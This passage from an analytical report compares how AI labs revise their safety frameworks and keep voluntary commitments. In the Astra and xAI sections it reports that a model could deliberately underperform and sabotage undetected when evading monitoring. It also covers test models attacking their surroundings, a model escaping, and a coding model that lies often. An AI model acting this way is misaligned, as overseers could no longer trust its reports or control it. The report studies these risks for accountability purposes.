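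A pause commitment can have the same problem. Suppose that promising to pause gives a lab 10 units of benefit in trust and recruitment. There is a 10% chance that the promise will require a pause, and the lab would lose 60 units by pausing. The expected loss from keeping the promise is 6 units, so the lab gains 4 on average and can make the promise sincerely. But if a pause is required and the lab would lose only 25 units by breaking its word, it will break its word.

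The lab may also do better to withdraw the promise early. Suppose it loses only 8 by doing so, because no dangerous model is waiting for release. If it would instead break the promise when a pause fell due, and lose 25, its expected loss is 25 times the chance of a pause falling due. At a 10% chance, the expected loss is 2.5, so the lab leaves the promise in place. At 40%, it is 10, so the lab does better to withdraw. Early withdrawal becomes the better choice once the chance exceeds 8/25, or 32%.

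Nobody in this example has to lie or learn anything surprising about AI. The employees who told Habryka that the policy bound the company may have been sincere. Karnofsky's answer to people who wanted Anthropic to wait also resembles the calculation. He thought that changing the policy at the last possible moment could send a much worse signal to other labs, and that that moment might come fairly soon.

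### Which explanation fits?

Escalation, time inconsistency and learning each predict something different about when a lab will revise its promises and in which direction.

| Explanation | When revisions should come | Direction | Fit with version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation of the effort to build frontier models | After evidence that the effort is failing | Removes reasons to stop | Direction fits; no clear evidence of failure |
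| Time inconsistency | When an expensive promise is likely to fall due | Looser where keeping the promise is expensive; cheap promises survive | Timing and direction fit |
| Learning | After new evidence, whether or not a promise is about to apply | Looser or stricter, depending on the evidence | Some real lessons, but the main obstacle was foreseeable |

Escalation has the weakest support. Anthropic's models were improving and its business was growing, so the case for escalation depends on judging the company by whether its safeguards were keeping up. Karnofsky also argued for abandoning a design he had helped create, whereas self-justification predicts that he would defend it. If the old policy was the failing course of action, dropping it was de-escalation.

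The learning account has more in its favour. Anthropic had learned how hard it was to establish whether a model was dangerous, and it used its experience with ASL-3 to set more realistic goals. But Karnofsky says that when he first promoted these policies, he already thought a company could not protect its weights from states if transformative AI came very soon. He had hoped that labs would eventually "figure something out". He had not expected people to treat the policies as hard commitments that were very difficult to revise.

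Time inconsistency fits the decision best. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment when its models were already close to one threshold, and less than nine months before it declared that another had been met. It kept the ASL-3 protections, which it had already built, and added reports that were far less burdensome than a pause. However, Karnofsky had begun pushing for the change a year earlier, before any model needed ASL-3, which counts against this explanation. Timing alone also cannot rule out learning, because a lab discovers the practical problems with a promise as it gets closer to having to keep it.

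In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the previous few months had convinced him that labs must improve their models more slowly. If the RSP simply followed what Anthropic had learned, one might have expected the company to restore some duty to wait, but by 2 December it had not. It had delayed work voluntarily and called for laws that would also bind its rivals. This is consistent with Anthropic having learned that a slowdown is necessary while still thinking that one lab should not promise to stop alone. Time inconsistency would become much harder to defend as the explanation if Anthropic restored a binding duty to pause while one of its models was close to triggering it.

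## How have OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI changed their frameworks?

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's first RSP, and rewrote it in April 2025. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI later published their own frameworks. OpenAI's two versions are the easiest to compare closely because both are long and specific, and the second has a changelog.

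### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which covered a model's ability to survive, copy itself and do AI research without people. It rated each risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after adding safeguards. It would release a model only if the remaining risk was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that risk was high or lower.

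OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept only the high and critical levels and tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | In the changelog? |
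|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Tracked risk that could block a release | Outside the framework | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked risk | "Research category" without thresholds | Yes |
| Standard for release | Remaining risk of medium or lower | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | Partly |
| Tests during training | Whenever effective compute more than doubles, or after a major algorithmic advance | When OpenAI's forecasts justify them | No |
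| Tests on versions trained for misuse | Part of the standard tests | Depends on what access users will have | Only the topic |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the test results, at intervals OpenAI chooses | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and it is feasible | No |
| Reports to the board | Monthly by default | No set interval | No |
| Safety drills | At least yearly | Lower priority | Yes |
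| Safeguards against a misaligned model | Evidence of alignment at the critical level | Safeguards from the high level of hacking ability | No |

OpenAI openly dropped persuasion from its framework. It argued that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It still planned to study persuasion and to police it through usage rules and investigations of misuse, but no level of it would now stop a release. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, wrote that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

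According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI's recent models had already reached medium on persuasion. If a model had reached high, OpenAI would have had to reduce the risk before releasing it. The timing therefore fits time inconsistency. However, OpenAI's criteria also have a rationale, since chatbots that slowly changed how a country votes would do serious harm that nobody could easily measure or date. But the criteria exclude harms that build up gradually and could still be remedied, however large they become.

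OpenAI's reason for deleting the low and medium levels is less convincing. It said in the changelog that they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work, yet medium had been the highest risk it would accept in a released model. The new standard requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk but sets no fixed level. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model meets it, and the company's leaders make the final decision.

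The old way of applying the standard had a flaw. OpenAI was supposed to repeat its tests of dangerous abilities on the model with safeguards added, but a model that refused every question would do badly on those tests and look safe, even if a determined user could get around the refusals. OpenAI now assesses each safeguard separately, which is a better method, but it could have made that change and still said how much risk it would accept.

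Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, warned readers not to rely on the changelog because it was incomplete. The texts confirm this. In the changelog, OpenAI did not mention that it had dropped the monthly reports, made outside checks more discretionary, or removed the rule requiring tests whenever effective compute doubled. It did mention a change to its methods for drawing out a model's abilities, but not that it had weakened its promise to test versions trained for misuse. Zhu's stricter disclosure standard was designed to catch cases like this last one, where a lab mentions a change but not its direction.

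OpenAI had a possible justification for dropping the compute rule. It explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that better reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A rule based on training compute would miss some of those improvements. But OpenAI did not connect this explanation to the rule's deletion, and it could have kept the rule alongside a broader one.

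### Thresholds that moved

OpenAI also changed its definition of the critical level for hacking. In 2023, a model reached that level if it could find unknown flaws and write working attacks on them "across all software projects", without human help. In 2025, it only had to do this in "many hardened real-world critical systems". In both versions, a model could also qualify by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack from only a general goal. The change made the framework stricter, because a model could reach the critical level more easily, but OpenAI did not point it out. It had no reason to hide a change that made it look more careful, so this omission, at least, was probably an oversight.

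OpenAI used to classify a model's biological risk as critical if the model enabled anyone to create a known weapon, but under the 2025 framework that ability alone makes the risk high. This matters because OpenAI must have safeguards against critical risks during development, while most safeguards against misuse at the high level can wait until release.

The threshold for self-improvement probably rose as well. Under the 2023 text, a model was critical if it could do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a way to halve the computing power needed for some result. Since 2025, a model has had to either be a superhuman research scientist or produce new generations of models five times as fast as in 2024, for several months. OpenAI's example is a jump like the one from o1 to o3 in four weeks, which implies 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

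A lab that doubled its pace would need 10 weeks for the same jump. In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its own threshold for automated research, based on an expected doubling, although it measures against a different baseline. By the speed test alone, OpenAI would have to be two and a half times faster than a lab that had doubled its pace to meet its threshold. But OpenAI promised to halt development of a critical model until it had specified adequate protections, and Anthropic has no such duty after its 2026 rewrite. OpenAI's threshold is therefore harder to reach but has a more severe consequence, so it isn't obvious which company's approach is safer.

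*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post by an outside critic, praised the new version for its clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together, and for covering misaligned models used inside the company. It also objected that OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

The section on misaligned models led to a dispute within a year. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as its first model with a high level of hacking ability. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's requirements. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that safeguards against misalignment applied only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods,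 which OpenAI had no robust way to test. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the wording was clear.

The text mostly supports the critics. OpenAI mentioned long-range autonomy in its description of the danger, but the requirement listed beside that description applies to any large-scale internal use, whether or not the model has such autonomy. Even on OpenAI's reading, a company that cannot measure an ability has little basis for assuming that a model lacks it.

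### OpenAI's competitor clause

The 2025 version also added a clause that lets OpenAI lower its requirements in an area where another developer develops or releases a model with high or critical abilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

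These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 exception, which could apply when a rival was about to pass a threshold. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival has already developed or released such a model. OpenAI must also announce the change, which would make it an honest revision if the announcement came before OpenAI relaxed the safeguards.

The protection is weaker than it looks. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 40%. OpenAI could let its own figure fall to 41% and still be more protective than the rival. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and it may not do so for long. If criminals can already use the rival's model, making a second model easy to misuse may add little risk. A third lab could then reason the same way. OpenAI wrote the clause partly to avoid a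 race to the bottom, and it does prevent OpenAI from becoming the least careful lab, but it also lets the least careful lab determine how far the others may lower their safeguards.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without invoking the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the risk already created by other companies' models. OpenAI did not commit to acknowledging that judgement publicly, so it could accept weaker safeguards because of a competitor, and outsiders would have trouble telling.

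### A critical model before the new rules

In April 2025, OpenAI had no models at the critical level and had not said what safeguards one would need. It expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. If a model did reach it, OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a critical standard.

In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level for hacking. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, it announced that it would pause only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. Whether this complied with the framework depends on what "specified" means. If drawing up new controls internally was enough, OpenAI could continue any work that met them. If it needed a published standard, it should have stopped all the work. The framework's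 wording supports either reading, and OpenAI alone decides which applies.

On 18 August, OpenAI was still promising to revise the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. Thresholds help only if a lab notices that a model is near one, and the July attack showed that OpenAI could miss this. It had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do.

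OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, declared that Astra was critical under the April 2025 definition and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI therefore reached the critical level before finishing the update it had expected, but not promised, to make first. The delay left OpenAI to set the standard for Astra while preparing to release it.

OpenAI published test results comparing Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol. In simulated hacking tests where a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task, Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform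 on tests without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected.

The framework gives readers no way to judge whether this evidence is reassuring or alarming, because OpenAI never said what refusal rate, or how much evasion, would be compatible with "sufficiently minimized" risk. OpenAI justified the release by citing Astra's own safeguards and did not rely on its competitor clause.

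OpenAI kept working on new rules afterwards. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the kind of detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to codify the practices.

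On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it presented as an explanation of how it contains, tests and monitors models during research, internal use and public release. An InfoQ article on the Chinese site ifeng (2026) instead described it as a new safety framework covering a model's whole life. According to InfoQ, OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet safety requirements, and it can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of deciding to halt it. The 35 seconds don't include the time taken to reach that decision. In August, OpenAI was aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and its staff then had up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm.

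InfoQ also reports that Pachocki proposed a different form of framework, in which labs would agree not to pass a certain level of general capability until their monitoring and security had reached set milestones. They could measure capability by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text (lower is better). This would still be an if-then commitment, but it would apply to every lab and would not depend on identifying each dangerous ability. However, a model could become much better at hacking while its perplexity barely changed.

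### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind based its Frontier Safety Framework on capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. In the first version, from May 2024, it aimed to test models for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In February 2025, it added recommended security levels and an approach to models that might deliberately undermine human control.

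The September 2025 version added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which the agency Winsome Marketing quotes as the ability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. It also addressed models that might interfere with people's ability to modify them or shut them down. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its thresholds to identify the threats that needed the most rigorous treatment, and described its overall risk assessments in more detail.

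More precise definitions can make a rule stricter or looser. For example, a threshold limited to the worst threats may exclude some lesser ones that the old wording covered. Google DeepMind said it would continue to apply safeguards before a model reached a threshold, which reduces this concern.

In April 2026, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. The company announced them by adding a passage to its September 2025 post, which people who had already read the post could easily miss. An extra level makes a framework stricter only if the lab must act when a model reaches it.

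Gallagher describes a dispute over when Google has to repeat its tests. By early 2026, Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February, it released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then added that Google had run further safety tests. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on that model.

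If Google did run the extra tests, it may have kept its promise to evaluate the update, but for a week the public had only Google's word that it had run them. The case also shows the trade-off in replacing a numerical trigger with a general one. A rule about "material" improvement covers gains from letting the model think for longer, which a rule about training compute might have missed, but it leaves Google to decide what is material.

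Meta's first framework, from February 2025, concentrated on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario if it could not reduce the risk, and not to release a model that would give significant help toward such a scenario without uniquely enabling it. The word "uniquely" makes the first promise depend on what competitors' models can do, without a separate clause about competitors. If another company's model already made the attack possible, Meta could argue that its own did not uniquely enable it.

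### xAI's missed date and honesty limit

At the Seoul summit, labs promised to publish their frameworks by February 2025. In February, xAI published a draft that Gallagher says consisted largely of placeholders. xAI promised in the draft to revise it within three months, but did not publish the fuller version until August. Gallagher calls this six months late, counting from the Seoul deadline, though it was about three months late by xAI's own deadline for the revision.

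The August version set a numerical limit on releasing a model, which is rare in these documents. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when a prompt pressures it. Those beliefs are first established with neutral questions, so simple mistakes do not count as lies.

About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a reported lying rate of 71.9%, above the limit of 50%. Measurement error could not plausibly explain the gap. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding.

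This argument has some merit, because MASK tests what a model says in conversation, and someone who uses a model only to write code may never face the situations in the benchmark. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, as coding agents do. A coding agent can do real damage if it lies about whether it ran the tests or which files it deleted. xAI would have had a stronger case if it had measured how often the model lied about its own work and published the result.

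xAI also had an easy way to avoid the dispute. It could have written in August that the limit covered only general-purpose assistants. It was presumably already testing Grok Code Fast 1 by then, so it may well have known that the exception would matter. Readers could have objected to the narrower rule before the release. Instead, xAI left the wording alone and declared an exception when a model failed. This was not entirely quiet, because the score and the reason both became public, but it was not an honest revision either.

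Gallagher adds that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just below the 50% limit. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but comparing it with the limit makes sense only if it is the rate of lying. On a test of 1,000 questions, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way, so the model's true rate could easily have been above 50%. To be confident of staying below the limit, a lab would have to aim for about 46%.

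### How much do the frameworks promise?

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on the same 65 criteria, which allows all these texts to be compared. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs itself. For each of the 780 scores, they published the supporting quotations and their reasoning, so that a company can point to the exact judgement it disputes. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%.

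They also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score any company achieved on each criterion. If one company scored 75% on one criterion and 0% on another, and a second company did the reverse, each would average 37.5%, but the ceiling would be 75%. The ceiling is the score a company could get just by copying the best existing practice on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
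|---|---|---|
| Governing itself | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Stelling and colleagues accept that the low medians may partly reflect how new the field is, since older industries had decades to develop the practices behind the criteria. This explanation is weakest for governance, because companies in other industries already know how to appoint a senior risk officer or involve internal auditors. Yet the median score for a risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. No company scored as much as 25% on defining how much risk was acceptable, which OpenAI left open when it replaced "medium" with "sufficiently minimize".

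Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened between versions without clear justification. They argue that unless labs publish changelogs and explain their changes, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weaker promise. OpenAI's changelog leaves out some of the changes, so having one is not enough. Since the scores measure only the text, a lab would score well with a precise framework it didn't follow, or badly with a vague one even if it was careful in practice.

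### Did the labs follow one another?

OpenAI has documented some of its borrowing. It acknowledged RSPs in its 2023 framework. In the 2025 version, it wrote that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled those in Anthropic's updated policy, and that Meta's framework had informed its criteria for which risks to track. Supporters of voluntary frameworks had hoped that good ideas would spread between labs in this way.

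Several labs also loosened their rules, though without any acknowledgement. Anthropic lengthened the interval between its scheduled tests from three months to six in October 2024, and in April 2025 OpenAI dropped its rule about testing whenever effective compute doubled. In those same months, Anthropic widened its exception for careless rivals and OpenAI introduced its competitor clause. OpenAI also stopped tracking nuclear and radiological weapons in April 2025, and Anthropic removed them from its risk categories in February 2026.

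The order of events cannot show that one lab copied another, because labs facing the same competitors and similar technical problems may reach the same answer separately. Even without copying, each change makes the next one easier to defend. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards can weaken collectively when several companies measure risk relative to their competitors.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework five months before Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own. Outside rules later led OpenAI to cover manipulation again. In May 2026, it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices met the requirements of California law and the EU's code of practice, which included covering harmful manipulation. According to the new document, the two together describe OpenAI's practices, though they may define catastrophic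 risk differently.

Gallagher criticises Anthropic for writing a separate, much thinner framework to comply with California's law while keeping its detailed promises in the RSP, where they are not legally binding. The law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. The more detail a lab puts into the binding document, the more ways it can break the law, so requiring labs to keep their promises can also encourage them to make fewer.

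## How often do AI labs keep their voluntary commitments?

The cases so far attracted attention because somebody thought a lab had broken a promise, so they cannot show how often labs keep their promises. Measuring that requires taking a set of promises that many companies made and checking whether each company kept them. Researchers and watchdogs have done this for two sets of promises to governments, one from 2023 and one from 2024.

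### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024.

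The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outside experts attack its models to find flaws. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own publications showed it had met. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%).

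| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Attacking models to find flaws | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

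The top score is high partly because half of the companies made no models that produce audio or images and received full marks by default. The other half averaged 84%, which is still the best result in the table.

Wang and colleagues report two scores for the security of model weights, 17% and 23%, and security ranks last with either one. The scores differ because the text lists Palantir among the companies with no points for security, while the table gives it all three points.

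A company can score low because it disclosed little, even if it kept its commitments. Wang and colleagues counted only evidence from a company's own documents, not leaks or journalism, and gave no point if they found none. But only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A lab may guard its weights well and say little about it, since describing its defences could help a thief. The 23% figure therefore measures what companies disclosed about security, and their actual security could be much better.

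The exception is the commitment to report publicly on models, because a company that publishes nothing about a model's limitations has clearly failed to report them. The 64% for this commitment is probably the study's best estimate of how often companies kept a promise, but it combines easy and awkward reports, which companies published at very different rates. All sixteen companies described what their models could do, which they would have done anyway to sell them, while only five published safety evaluations.

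Some scores are probably too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company acted against it elsewhere. Meta, for example, earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Every company earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum because all of them belonged to the same government consortium.

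The scores also depend heavily on judgement. Two researchers scored each company separately and initially agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, compared with about 50% if both had guessed at random, saying yes about half the time. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the wording of the commitments, which never specified what would count as "advancing privacy", for example.

### The Seoul commitments

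The promises sixteen companies made in Seoul in May 2024 are easier to check because they had a deadline. Under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each company would publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how the company would stay below them. If a company could not keep a model's risk below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model.

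How many companies kept this promise depends on how strictly one reads it. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, announced nine days after the deadline that ten of the sixteen had not fulfilled every part. It gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-, and gave six companies an F. Meta was among the ten even though it had published a framework that month, so a company could meet the deadline and still fail on the content.

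Eight of the twenty signatories had not published a framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories: Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. MiniMax and 01.AI were not among the original sixteen signatories. The UK government's official list, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), added the later signatories only three days before the Paris summit, which left very little time to write a framework.

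| Standard | Companies that met it |
|---|---|
| Fulfilled every part of the promise, as judged in February 2025 | 6 of 16 |
| Published any framework by November 2025 | 12 of 20 |
| Published any framework by June 2026 (only signatories that the Future of Life Institute graded) | 5 of 7 |

The deadline seems to have made some companies act. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least twelve companies with frameworks by November 2025, more than half of which had announced theirs that year. But *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) had already counted twelve in May. Almost every company that published by November had therefore done so within three months of the deadline, and most of the others still had no framework six months later.

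Meeting the deadline could also mean very little. xAI (2025) published its draft on the day of the summit, but expected it to apply only to "future models not currently in development", which excluded every model xAI was selling or building. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticized xAI for removing the draft's test thresholds from the August version, though that version did contain the limit on lying.

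The governments that had collected these promises did little to follow up on them. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the organisers of the Paris summit left the subject out of the programme. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports that participants instead presented company frameworks in hotels around the city. A company that had not published a framework could therefore attend the summit without having to explain why on stage.

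In the Seoul text, the companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are intolerable. That promise has no exception for careless rivals, while Anthropic's version 3.0 and OpenAI's competitor clause both make allowances for them. The companies could reply that they set their own thresholds, and that the text lets them consider "other relevant risk factors", a phrase that could be stretched to include what rivals have already released.

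The signatories also promised to be open about changes to their approach and to give reasons. They mostly kept this promise if publishing the new text with a general explanation is enough. But if they had to identify each change, they broke it whenever they left a weakened commitment out of their changelogs, which Zhu found they often did.

### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a broader scope. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades.

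| Company | Overall grade | Score (A = 4.0) | Seoul framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Published |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Published |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Published |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Published |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D- | 0.88 | Signed but did not publish |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | Did not sign |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | Published |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | Did not sign |
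| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Signed but did not publish |

These grades measure how careful the experts thought each company was, not how many promises it kept, so a company that promised little and did all of it could still get a failing grade.

In its one finding about broken promises, the index concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier pledges to pause if their models came close to a danger threshold. A comparison of the old and new frameworks supports this for Anthropic and OpenAI. For the other two, the index's discussion relies on a single reviewer, who thought that Google DeepMind had "effectively voided" its pledge and that Meta had also backslid.

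Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went further and said that companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The companies' frameworks don't include such a plan. Anthropic, for example, must still justify the risks in its Risk Reports. Russell's claim is more accurate if rivals are reckless, because Anthropic no longer promises to stop in that case.

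The index also lists the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. OpenAI had published its first framework two and a half years earlier. If the index is right about OpenAI, the company was releasing frontier models throughout that time under a policy it had not fully implemented.

Such entries rest largely on the companies' own accounts because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted, there are still no standardised external audits. In May 2025, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* identified only two companies, Anthropic and the Emirati firm G42, that had committed to commissioning outside compliance reviews. The vague wording that Stelling and colleagues criticised would also make audits difficult.

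### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over four years. Ten months later, both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never came close to giving it 20%.

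Sam Altman told Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do on safety. In August 2024, he wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company, "as we said last july", but this differed from what OpenAI had said in July 2023.

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and had 300 a year later. The original promise would be worth 20 units, all for research on controlling very advanced AI. The new one would be worth 60, but it covers anything OpenAI counts as safety work, including filters and tests that its products needed anyway. The larger promise could therefore be easier to keep. Outsiders cannot check either version without a breakdown of how OpenAI uses its computing power.

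The four years do not end until July 2027, but that is a weak defence of OpenAI because the team that was supposed to do the work no longer exists. If Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI quietly cut corners for ten months by refusing the team what it had publicly promised, without retracting the promise. Altman's later statement changed the promise without acknowledging the change.

### Late and missing system cards

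In both the White House and Seoul commitments, companies promised to report publicly on their models' abilities and limitations. The Seoul text sets no deadline for these reports, but a system card is most useful on release day, when people start to rely on the model.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental and that the card would come with the finished product. This explanation has some merit, since a company can learn from a limited trial. But calling the model experimental did not make it safer for the members of the public who could already use it.

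In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The company published one about six weeks later, on the same day as its full safety framework.

OpenAI never published a system card for GPT-4.1, which it released in April 2025. It said the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. That argument is reasonable, because the Seoul commitments apply only to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and OpenAI already had stronger reasoning models. However, omitting the card was a change in OpenAI's practice. Two months earlier, it had published one for GPT-4.5, which it also said was not a frontier model.

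Labs have also been slow to let outsiders examine models before release. Four leading developers agreed to allow this at the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Security Institute the promised access. By 2025 the institute was testing Anthropic's models before release.

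### Which promises do labs keep?

The table sorts the main promises discussed so far by what happened to them.

| Outcome | Promises |
|---|---|
| Kept | Describing what models can do (all sixteen White House signatories); publishing a framework by February 2025 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta) |
| Late | xAI's full framework; cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4; access for the UK's testers |
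| Reinterpreted | OpenAI's 20% pledge; xAI's limit on lying; public reporting, in the case of GPT-4.1 |
| Dropped openly | Anthropic's pause commitment; OpenAI's limits on persuasion |
| Dropped silently | OpenAI's monthly reports to its board and its rule about testing whenever effective compute doubled; probably the frameworks that Mistral and Z.ai owe |

Labs mostly kept promises that took little effort or helped sell their products. The promises they fulfilled late tended to require documents or access to be ready at launch. They reinterpreted promises with undefined terms, such as "frontier" or "safety", when a strict reading would have been inconvenient.

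Whether a lab drops a promise openly seems to depend on how well known the promise is. Anthropic could not have deleted its pause commitment without anyone noticing, and OpenAI's persuasion category was one of only four in its first framework, so its removal would also have been noticeable. Few people outside OpenAI would have noticed the absence of a monthly report to the board. If this is right, a lab's openness about revising a well-known promise is weak evidence of how it treats its lesser-known ones.

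The table is not a random sample, so the number of entries in each row doesn't measure how often labs keep their commitments. It probably leaves out many promises that labs kept, and others that they dropped, without anyone noticing.

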